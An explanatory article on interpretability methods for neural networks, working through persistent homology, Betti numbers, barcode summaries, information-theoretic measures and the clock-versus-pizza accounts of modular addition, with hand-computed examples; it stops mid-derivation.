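# Topological data analysis and information theory as tools for explaining AI models

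## Models, explanations and the two kinds of measurement

Researchers use two branches of applied mathematics, topological data analysis and information theory, to study how artificial intelligence models work. Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of points, including how many separate pieces it has and whether it forms loops or surrounds empty space. Information theory measures uncertainty and how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Both apply to neural networks because a network turns every input into lists of numbers, and researchers can measure the distances between these lists and estimate their probabilities.

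Outside help of this kind is necessary because nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models. All the numbers inside a network can be inspected, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

### Layers, activations and attention weights

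A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and passes each resulting number through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

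A layer's activation is the vector it produces for one input. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. Ten thousand inputs give ten thousand points. Together, these points form the layer's representation of those inputs. They are also a point cloud, the kind of object that topological methods work on.

Language models split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and compute an activation for each token at each layer. Most are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Transformers pass information between tokens through a calculation called attention. Each layer derives three vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To score each token that a given token may draw on, the layer takes the dot product of the given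 token's query and the other's key, then divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key. It converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The given token then receives the average of the value vectors, using these weights.

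The original model ran eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer. A transformer adds their output to the token's existing activation instead of replacing it. Apart from some rescaling, the activation at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention weights show where a token's new information came from, and Vaswani and colleagues noticed that many heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. Whether the weights are enough to explain a model's output has been disputed since soon afterwards. A token can have a large weight but contribute almost nothing if its value vector is nearly zero. The weights are still useful data, because one head's weights form a network of links between tokens, whose shape one can study, and each token's weights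 form a probability distribution.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a model

People usually explain why a model gave one particular output with a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, the attribution might give positive scores to sneezing and headache and a negative score to the absence of fatigue.

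*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a method called LIME. It makes many altered copies of one input by removing parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and presents the few largest coefficients as the explanation.

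*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) set out SHAP, which scores features using cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive scoring method that has this property, gives absent features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution rises.

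That uniqueness result holds only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Exact calculation also has to cover every subset of the features, which is over a million subsets for twenty features. In practice people approximate, often by assuming that the features are independent. A single score per feature also hides cooperation between features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a review contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise, and a feature is absent when its word is missing from the review. Each word gets a score of one half, the same as if each had contributed half on its own. LIME has other limitations. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no list of present and absent patches can express.

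These are problems of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods barely respond to changes in the model's parameters, even though an explanation of the model should depend on them.

Even a faithful attribution may show that a word mattered without showing how the model represents the word or what later layers do with it. Those questions concern the model's inner organisation, including which inputs a layer places close together, what it keeps and discards, and how all this changes with depth. Most topological work on networks studies this organisation. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) sorted the literature by whether it examined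 a network's wiring, its input and output spaces, its internal representations or its training, and found the largest number of contributions in the study of internal representations.

### Counting pieces, loops and cavities

Betti numbers count the connected pieces (β₀), independent loops (β₁) and cavities (β₂) in a set of points, where a cavity is a hollow enclosed by a surface. A loop counts only if no patch of surface within the set fills it in. For example, three edges joined in a triangle form one loop, but the loop no longer counts if the triangle's interior is included.

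The standard examples appear in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a study of networks that learn modular addition.

| Shape | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Cavities (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The torus has two loops because one can travel around the central hole or around the tube, and neither route can slide into the other. Its cavity is the inside of the tube. Stretching or bending any of these shapes doesn't change the numbers as long as nothing tears or sticks together, so a circle and a long crumpled oval have the same numbers.

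A finite set of points has no loops, only separate pieces, one for each point. To give it a shape, one chooses a distance, joins every pair of points within that distance of each other, and fills in triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues wherever all the corners are joined to each other. The result is called the Vietoris-Rips complex. The review *Topological Data Analysis* (Georgiou, Kotsiantis and Sereti, 2026) describes this construction and several alternatives.

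Twelve points equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, like the hours on a clock, are each about 0.52 from their neighbours. With a joining distance of 0.4, nothing connects and the Betti numbers are (12, 0, 0). At 0.6, each point joins its two neighbours, the ring closes, and the numbers become (1, 1, 0), those of a circle. At 2, the full width of the circle, every point joins every other, the interior fills up, and the numbers are (1, 0, 0), those of a disc. The Betti numbers therefore depend on the scale, and no single scale is right in general. Persistent homology runs through all scales and records in a barcode the distances at which each hole appears and disappears.

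### Measuring information

The basic quantity of information theory is the entropy of a random variable X, its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. Entropy is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The attention weights from earlier, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have an entropy of about 1.20 bits, compared with 1.58 for an even spread over three tokens. Entropy can therefore measure how narrowly a head concentrates its attention.

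Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It has the same value in both directions, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose X is a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is a copy that is correct 90% of the time whichever value X has. Before seeing the copy, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about X. Afterwards, the observer gives probability 0.9 to the value the copy shows and 0.1 to the other. Write H(0.1) for the entropy of that two-way split:

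H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The copy therefore carries 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes almost half the information because the copy does not show which tenth is wrong.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence of P from Q is 0.53 bits and the divergence of Q from P is 0.74 bits. Researchers use this divergence to measure how much a model's output probabilities change after an intervention on its activations.

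It is no accident that 0.53 turned up again. In the copying example Q is what the observer believed beforehand and P is what the observer believes after seeing the copy, and mutual information is the average divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones. Equivalently, it is the divergence between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent:

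I(X;Y) = D( p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y) )

One theorem about mutual information matters a great deal for layered models. Suppose Z comes from Y alone, by any calculation, possibly with added randomness but with no further access to X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Anyone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so the pair (Y, Z) contains exactly as much information about X as Y does. Z alone cannot contain more than the pair, so it cannot contain more than Y. If the copy is itself copied with another 10% error rate, the result matches the original bit 82% of the time and retains about 0.32 of the 0.53 bits of information.

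In a chain of layers, then, no layer can hold more information about the correct label than the input or any earlier layer. In a transformer, this limit applies to all of a layer's token activations taken together. A single token's activation can gain information about the label with depth, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

### What the tools do without

Much of the work on inner organisation starts with a concept that a person has named. A researcher who suspects that a layer encodes grammatical number, for example, collects labelled sentences and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. Other methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues consider this linear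 representation hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, but list counterexamples. Both approaches can easily miss structure that researchers did not think to look for.

If a layer arranges the months of the year in a ring, projecting the ring onto any straight line makes different positions on it coincide, almost everywhere in pairs. Betti numbers can detect the ring without anyone supplying the word "month" or guessing an axis. Mutual information can also detect relationships that are not linear. For example, if X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared, the correlation between them is zero, yet Y provides 0.92 bits of information about X. Mutual information does require someone to choose two variables, but these can be the input and a layer, or two layers, with no human category involved. If the target is a label, the researcher must supply it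 but need not guess how the layer encodes it.

This generality has a different drawback for each tool. In the topological calculation, the Vietoris-Rips construction uses only pairwise distances and no labels, so a perfect ring of activations may be unrelated to the task. The analyst must also choose how to measure distance, and Georgiou and colleagues warn that results are highly sensitive to such choices.

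Mutual information does not depend on distance, so any reversible rearrangement of the activations preserves it. For example, an encrypted message carries as much information about its contents as the plain text does, for someone with the key and unlimited time to decrypt it. By the data-processing inequality, deep layers cannot add information about the input, but they can put it into a form that the next step can use. Mutual information does not measure this improvement. It is also hard to estimate from a limited sample of long activation vectors.

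Suppose the twelve points on the clock face are equally likely, with six labelled A and six labelled B. Each position determines its label, so position carries 1 bit about the label. Scattering the points destroys the ring, but position still carries 1 bit as long as no two points coincide. If the points stay in place and a fresh coin toss sets the label each time one comes up, the mutual information falls to zero and the ring is unchanged. Neither measurement detects how the labels are arranged around the ring. A single straight line can separate the labels if A fills one half of the ring and B the other, but not if they alternate. In both cases, the Betti numbers at a joining distance of 0.6 are (1, 1, 0) and the mutual information is 1 bit.

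## Computing persistent homology from a model's activations

Persistent homology removes the need to choose a single joining distance, but an analyst must still decide what each point represents and how to measure the distance between two points before computing any topology.

### Choosing the points

Researchers often build a point cloud with one point per prompt. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) used the activation of each prompt's last token at a given layer, typically a vector of 4,096 numbers. They chose the last token because its activation combines information from the whole input. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses the same kind of cloud, with 250 prompts at each of five layers, and repeats the measurement as training proceeds. Comparing such clouds can reveal differences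 between collections of prompts, but the method can't analyze a prompt on its own because a single point has no shape.

One can compute a barcode for a single prompt by using each token as a point. *TIPS* (2026) does this for questions, layer by layer, after reducing the number of dimensions. A longer question has more tokens and so more bars, which means that counts and totals partly measure the length of the text.

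Neurons can also serve as points. For a single input, Fay and colleagues compared two layers of equal width by plotting each neuron in a plane, with its value in one layer as the first coordinate and its value in the other as the second. Values in consecutive layers are highly correlated, so most points lie near the diagonal. Neurons whose values change a lot lie away from it and can form loops. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), each point is an attention head, represented by its table of attention weights written out as one long vector.

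A loop among prompts might be a ring of months or weekdays, while a loop in the neuron plane is only a gap in a scatter plot of old values against new ones.

### Choosing the distance

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, is the usual default. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely the cloud spreads in each direction:

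d(x,y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation before combining them.

The choice matters because transformer activations are often anisotropic, meaning they spread much further in some directions than others. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 in one direction and 1 in all the rest. Squared Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so the wide direction contributes about 10,000 times as much as any other. A ring lying in two of the narrow directions would barely show up in the barcode.

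In *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models* (2026), Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues report that researchers usually respond to anisotropy by switching to cosine distance or normalising the activations first. They describe cosine distance as less sensitive to anisotropy, but that depends on where the anisotropy comes from. If all activations share a large common component, the angles between them are small. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their average is subtracted. Cosine distance also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance from the first to the last is 1, while the two steps through the middle vector are only 0.29 each. The persistent homology calculation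 still runs, since it needs only a number for each pair of points.

Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, but a matrix estimated from 250 prompts in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse, so one must first reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the matrix. The distance also equalises the data's spread across directions, which magnifies directions that contain mostly noise.

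### Building the filtration

A simplex is a point, an edge, a filled triangle, a filled tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional analogue. The Vietoris-Rips complex includes a simplex once the joining distance reaches the length of the simplex's longest edge. Each simplex stays in the complex as the joining distance grows from zero, so the complexes form a nested sequence, called the Vietoris-Rips filtration. The complex changes only when the joining distance reaches the distance between some pair of points.

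Each hole contributes one bar to the barcode, running from the distance at which it appears (its birth) to the distance at which it disappears (its death). Every point starts as its own piece, so all the pieces have birth 0. When two pieces merge, one bar ends. One piece always survives, so one zero-dimensional bar never ends.

For the twelve points on the clock face, eleven zero-dimensional bars end at a distance of 0.52, when neighbours join. The loop appears at the same distance and disappears at 1.73, when points four hours apart join and their triangles cover the middle.

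Some authors grow a ball around each point and record its radius instead of the distance between points. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (Atienza, Gonzalez-Diaz and Rucco, 2017) uses this convention, which halves every birth and death value. Comparing barcodes from different papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

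### Two barcodes by hand

Take the four corners of a unit square. The sides have length 1 and the diagonals have length √2, about 1.414.

- Below a distance of 1 there are four separate pieces.
- At 1 the four sides enter. The pieces merge into one, which ends three bars, and the sides enclose a loop.
- At 1.414 the diagonals enter. Every triangle now has all its edges, so the triangles fill the loop.

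The barcode has three finite zero-dimensional bars that end at 1, one that never ends, and a loop that lives from 1 to 1.414.

Now take a rectangle with sides of 1 and 3. Its diagonals have length √10, about 3.162.

- At 1 the two short sides enter, and four pieces become two.
- At 3 the two long sides enter. One of them joins the two pieces and the other closes the loop.
- At 3.162 the diagonals enter and the triangles fill the loop.

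The finite zero-dimensional bars end at 1, 1 and 3, and the loop lasts from 3 to 3.162. The rectangle encloses three times the area of the square, but its loop has a much shorter bar, 0.162 against 0.414. The length of a bar shows the range of joining distances over which a hole persists, not the hole's size.

Software computes the same result with linear algebra. It lists the simplices in order of entry and records in a matrix which edges bound each triangle, which points bound each edge, and so on. Column operations like those of Gaussian elimination then pair each simplex that creates a hole with the simplex that fills it. In the square, three of the six edges merge pieces and the other three create loops. The diagonals create two of those loops, which triangles fill at the same distance, so their bars have length zero and the barcode omits them.

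As a rule of thumb, people read long bars as structure and short ones as noise. *Topological Methods in Machine Learning* (Coskunuzer and Akçora, 2024) gives the example of a cavity that lasts from 0.3 to 9.7, which it describes as important, and one that lasts from 4.2 to 4.6, which is probably noise. But the rectangle's short bar comes from a genuine loop among four exactly placed points, and the paper adds that in some tasks the number and position of the short bars carry the useful information.

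### Turning a barcode into numbers

Barcodes have different numbers of bars, so most statistical methods cannot use them directly. The simplest summary is total persistence, the sum of the bar lengths. The finite zero-dimensional bars have a total persistence of 3 for the square and 5 for the rectangle.

Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total is divided. If the bars have lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ that add up to L, then

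E = −Σ (ℓᵢ/L) ln(ℓᵢ/L)

The square's three finite bars each have a share of 1/3, so E = ln 3, about 1.10 nats. The rectangle's shares are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5:

E = −2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.64 + 0.31 = 0.95 nats

The formula is the same as for Shannon entropy, but the "probabilities" are shares of total length, so the result is neither the entropy of the activations nor a measure of how much information they carry about the input.

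Atienza and colleagues note that persistent entropy for n bars lies between 0 and ln n, and reaches ln n when all the bars are equally long. Multiplying every distance by a constant leaves it unchanged. Because the maximum grows with n, Sekuloski and colleagues cannot be right that it is also independent of the number of features. The entropy also depends on how the endless bar is treated. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* leaves it out, while Atienza and colleagues cut it off at a finite length and keep it. On the square, their rule gives 1.37 nats instead of 1.10.

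Other summaries keep the positions of the bars. A persistence landscape turns each bar into a tent that rises from zero at the bar's birth to a peak halfway along and falls back to zero at its death. The peak's height is half the bar's length. The first landscape function follows the highest tent at each distance, the next follows the second highest, and so on. The square's loop gives a peak of 0.207 at 1.207, and the rectangle's gives 0.081 at 3.081. A persistence image starts from the persistence diagram, where each bar is a point with its birth and death as coordinates. It places a smooth bump on each point, usually weighted by the bar's length, and adds up the bumps over a grid of pixels. The analyst must choose the width of the bumps, the weights and the grid.

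Fay and colleagues used 41 simple statistics, of which 19 describe the pieces, 21 describe the loops, and one is the ratio of the number of loops to the number of pieces. The statistics include averages and quartiles of births, deaths and lengths, as well as total persistence and persistent entropy.

### Pieces and minimum spanning trees

The lengths of the finite zero-dimensional bars in the barcode are exactly the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree connects all the points with edges that form no closed circuit, and a minimum spanning tree does so with the smallest total length.

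1. Every piece has birth 0, so the length of a finite bar is the distance at which a merger ends it.
2. Only edges can merge pieces, because a triangle or larger simplex never enters before its edges. So it is enough to add the edges one at a time from shortest to longest, taking ties in any order.
3. If a new edge connects two points in the same piece, the number of pieces stays the same. If it connects two different pieces, they merge and one bar ends at the length of that edge. Keep the edges that merge pieces and discard the rest.
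4. A kept edge never closes a circuit, since its ends were in different pieces. Going from n pieces to one takes n − 1 mergers, so the kept edges form a spanning tree, and their lengths are the lengths of the finite bars.
5. This tree has the smallest possible total length. Take any minimum spanning tree T that differs from it, and let *e* be the first kept edge missing from T. Adding *e* to T closes a circuit. Just before *e* entered, its two ends lay in different pieces, so the circuit must contain another edge *f* that also runs between different pieces. The procedure had not yet reached *f*, so *f* is at least as long as *e*. Replacing *f* with *e* gives a spanning tree that is no longer than T. Since T was already minimal, *e* and *f* have the same length. Repeating the exchange turns T into the tree of kept edges without changing the list of lengths.

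Steps 2 to 4 are Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to find a minimum spanning tree. They also describe single-linkage clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of members. The bar lengths are the distances at which those mergers happen. Statisticians have used single-linkage clustering for decades, and it gives more information than this part of persistent homology because it also records which points merged.

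The identity holds for any choice of distance. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compute sums of bar lengths, each raised to a chosen power, directly from the tree. Such sums also appear in estimators of entropy.

In Fay and colleagues' experiments, the statistic that best separated two kinds of prompt was the mean death of the zero-dimensional bars, which track connected components. This is the average edge length of a minimum spanning tree, and it measures how far apart neighbouring groups of activations lie.

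*TIPS* points out that the edge lengths of the tree do not determine the loops, so loops add information. For example, four points in a straight line, one unit apart, have the same zero-dimensional bars as the corners of a unit square, but only the square forms a loop. On the line, each edge added at a distance of 2 immediately completes a triangle, so no loop forms.

### What stability guarantees

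Activations are noisy and samples differ, so it matters how much a barcode can change when the points move. The usual measure of this change is the bottleneck distance between the two barcodes. A pairing matches bars in one barcode with bars in the other and may leave some unpaired. The mismatch for a pair is the larger of the difference in births and the difference in deaths, and the mismatch for an unpaired bar is half its length. Each pairing has a largest mismatch, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest of these over all possible pairings.

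Pairing the square's loop bar with the rectangle's would give a distance of 2. Leaving both unpaired gives only 0.207, so that is the distance between the loops. For the pieces, the best matching leaves the rectangle's bar of length 3 unpaired, which gives a distance of 1.5. The related Wasserstein distance combines the differences from all the bars instead of taking the largest, so many small differences can add up.

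Suppose one can match the points of a cloud V with those of a cloud W so that no pairwise distance changes by more than δ. The stability theorem then states that

bottleneck distance between the barcodes of V and W ≤ δ

Each simplex enters the filtration at the length of its longest edge, so if no distance between activations changes by more than δ, no simplex enters more than δ earlier or later. Noise that moves every activation by at most ε changes these distances by at most 2ε. The endpoints of bars in the barcode therefore shift by at most 2ε, though bars of length 4ε or less may appear or vanish.

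The theorem's bound depends on the largest change, not the average one, so it gives little protection against outliers. For example, a thirteenth point at the centre of the clock face would be at distance 1 from every other point, so at that distance it would join all of them and fill the ring. The loop would then die at 1 instead of 1.73, and its bar would shrink from 1.21 to 0.48.

*Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (Walch, 2025) reports a similar effect in a cloud of 600 points. Adding noise to only 10 of them produced a mean squared error of 0.0005 but a bottleneck distance of 0.24 for the loops. The noise also completely removed the cloud's torsion, a kind of twist found in shapes built from Möbius strips. Standard barcodes do not display torsion directly.

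The guarantee also doesn't cover every summary. Sekuloski and colleagues write that Betti curves, which count the holes at each distance, share the barcode's robustness, but Coskunuzer and Akçora list them as generally unstable. For example, at a joining distance of exactly 1, the square has one piece, but it has four if its sides grow even slightly. Landscapes and images are stable in Coskunuzer and Akçora's sense. Atienza and colleagues proved that persistent entropy is continuous, but in their proof the permitted movement shrinks as the number of bars grows.

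A change of units or distance can also be far larger than the small changes the theorem covers. The 1-by-3 rectangle is the unit square with one coordinate multiplied by three. The table shows the rectangle's barcode under the three distances, with the rectangle centred at the origin for the cosine calculation.

| Points and distance | Finite zero-dimensional bars end at | Loop lives from | Persistent entropy of those bars |
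|---|---|---|---|
| Square, Euclidean | 1, 1, 1 | 1 to 1.414 | 1.10 nats |
| Rectangle, Euclidean | 1, 1, 3 | 3 to 3.162 | 0.95 nats |
| Rectangle, cosine | 0.2, 0.2, 1.8 | 1.8 to 2 | 0.60 nats |
| Rectangle, Mahalanobis | 2, 2, 2 | 2 to 2.828 | 1.10 nats |

Mahalanobis distance undoes the stretching and gives the barcode of a square with sides of 2. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the stretching affects what the model computes, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, in a simple network that replaces negative numbers with zero, tripling a neuron's incoming weights and constant and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the network's output the same for every input, but can change the Euclidean barcode of that layer.

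### Keeping the calculation affordable

The amount of computation depends on the number of simplices. Finding loops requires every possible triangle, and n points have n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 of them, which is 669,920 for 160 points and about 11.4 billion for 4,096. The number of coordinates hardly matters, since it affects only the initial table of distances.

In the worst case, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simplices. The number of triangles grows as the cube of the number of points, so the worst-case bound for finding loops grows as the ninth power of the number of points, and doubling the points multiplies it by about 512. Sekuloski and colleagues give the running time as cubic in the number of points, which is far too low for this worst case.

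Real data rarely come near this bound, and good software avoids most of the computation. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes a program that recomputes parts of the matrix when needed instead of storing all of it. The program finds the zero-dimensional bars with Kruskal's algorithm and identifies most zero-length bars without any column operations. It also stops once some point lies within the joining distance of all the others, because no hole can survive beyond that distance. For 192 points and holes up to cavities, the textbook method processes about 56 million columns, compared with about 1.16 million for Ripser's method. On a desktop computer, Ripser took 0.66 seconds and 116 megabytes for 192 points on a sphere, while an older program, Dionysus, took 596 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes. Ripser took 2.4 seconds to compute only the pieces and loops in a cloud of 2,000 points.

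Ripser is still used, often through Python. Ripser++, described in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), moves much of the work to graphics processors. GUDHI and giotto-tda offer a wider range of constructions, and Persim computes distances between barcodes.

Larger collections require sampling. Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations for each condition and layer, and computed each subsample's barcode with Ripser++. Subsamples being compared should have the same size, because a larger sample of the same shape has closer neighbours and therefore shorter zero-dimensional bars.

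Subsamples also overlap. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* draws 64 subsamples of 160 prompts each from a pool of only 250, so any two share about 102 prompts on average. Their barcodes are therefore more alike than they would be if each subsample used new prompts. Treating them as 64 independent observations would make a measured difference seem more certain than it is, which is one reason to use a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the prompts themselves.

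Landmark methods build simplices only on a small set of representative points, called landmarks, and use the remaining points to determine which landmarks to connect. One version connects two landmarks when they are the two nearest to some data point. The resulting witness complex is far smaller than the full one, but its barcode is an approximation that depends on the choice of landmarks.

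## Finding the shape of what a network has learned

A disc, a circle and a torus have different Betti numbers, so an analyst can match a layer's activations to one of these shapes if the numbers stay constant over a wide range of joining distances. Establishing what the shape implies about the model's computation is harder, and it helps to have competing explanations that predict different shapes.

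### Betti numbers that fall with depth

In an early large study, *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained small networks to separate two classes of points that they had deliberately tangled together, then computed the Betti numbers of one class at every layer. In one data set, nine discs sat inside the nine holes of a larger disc. In another, nine solid rings each passed through a ring from the other class. The third had nine sets of nested spheres. They trained at least 30 networks of each design to almost perfect accuracy. The Betti numbers fell with depth, usually to (1, 0, 0), as if the network had gathered the whole class into one lump.

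The Betti numbers fell faster in networks using ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, than in networks using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. ReLU can send many points to the same place, which merges pieces and closes holes. Tanh never sends two different numbers to the same value, so in exact arithmetic it cannot do this. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that rounding errors explain the drop they saw with tanh. The Betti numbers may also have partly measured geometry rather than topology.

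Their choice of distance makes that possible. They linked each point to its *k* nearest neighbours and measured distance by counting links, which reduces the effect of stretching but doesn't remove it. They picked *k* and the joining distance so that the Betti numbers computed for the input were correct, then kept both settings at every layer. For images of handwritten zeros, whose true Betti numbers are unknown, they tried three joining distances. At 1.5, the sum of the Betti numbers in a ReLU network fell from 525 in the input to 1 by the sixth layer. At 3.5, the sum was already 1 in the input, so it couldn't fall any further.

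*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) presents a method that does not require choosing a distance between activations. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. It can change the topology of the data only by flattening a region or by sending points from different regions to the same output. The method searches for points that share an output, glues them together in the input, and counts the holes in the result. On smaller versions of the three data sets, the standard method reproduced the rapid fall, but the gluing method showed a more gradual one. In a separate test, persistent homology found a loop where the two ends of a curve came close but did not meet.

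The gluing method can miss some coincidences because it checks only regions that contain data points, but the comparison still suggests that much of the early drop came from bending and squeezing. A classifier doesn't need simple shapes, since a flat boundary can separate two side-by-side rings with both loops intact. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) still uses the original procedure, adapting it to another family of networks and keeping the joining distances fixed.

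### Two accounts of addition on a circle

Modular addition allows a sharper test. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59, so 50 and 20 give 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible pairs. Networks trained on such tasks tend to place the numbers around a circle, a regularity for which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies. The numbers *a* and *b* sit at the angles

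u = 2πfa/59 and v = 2πfb/59

where the whole number *f* is the circle's frequency. With *f* = 1 the numbers run in order. With *f* = 17, adding one moves 17/59 of the way around. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two ways of getting from the circle to the answer. In the clock account, which came from earlier work, the network adds the angles. It computes

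cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and the matching formula for the sine, so every pair with the same sum lands on the same point of a new circle. This requires multiplication, which attention can supply.

In the pizza account, the network adds the two vectors instead. On an ordinary clock face, 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 5 and 7 all add up to 12, and each pair's midpoint lies on the line between 12 and 6. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, surrounded by a pair of "pizza slices", so the network can read the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. The method fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 9 and 3 add up to 12, while 10 and 4 add up to 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

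The pizza account gives a candidate answer *c*, at the angle w = 2πfc/59, the score

|cos((u − v)/2)| × cos(u + v − w)

The clock formula lacks the first factor, so only the pizza formula predicts that the correct answer's score depends on the distance between *a* and *b*.

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention weights were fixed and equal with one that learned its attention weights. When they isolated single circles in the equal-weight network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also compared the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs the same distance apart with its spread across all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 with equal weights, so distance accounted for most of the variation, and 0.85 with learned attention. They concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn different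 algorithms.

The two accounts predict different shapes for the 3,481 pairs just after the network combines its inputs. A network could also keep both circles side by side.

| How the network combines *a* and *b* | Coordinates of each pair | Shape | Dimensions | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the angles (clock) | cos(u + v), sin(u + v) | Circle | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Adds the vectors (pizza) | cos u + cos v, sin u + sin v | Disc | 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
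| Keeps both circles | cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v | Torus | 4 | (1, 2, 1) |

### How phases produce a disc or a torus

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, tested these possibilities on four designs. Two were the transformers, one with equal attention weights and one with learned weights. The other two had no attention. One added the vectors for *a* and *b* before processing them, and the other joined them end to end.

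The paper studies groups of neurons instead of single ones. For each neuron, it records the value before the non-linear function for every pair (*a*, *b*) in a 59-by-59 table. A Fourier transform of the table gives the neuron's main frequency. Neurons with the same frequency form a group, and each pair becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron in the group.

Earlier work had found that neurons in the first layer closely follow the formula

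N(a, b) = cos(u + φ) + cos(v + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are constants, called phases, that differ from neuron to neuron. If φ and ψ are equal within every neuron, the addition formula for cosines gives

N = (cos u + cos v) cos φ − (sin u + sin v) sin φ

The inputs enter only through the two sums in brackets, so all the points lie in a plane and form the pizza disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the formula becomes

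N = cos u cos φ − sin u sin φ + cos v cos ψ − sin v sin ψ

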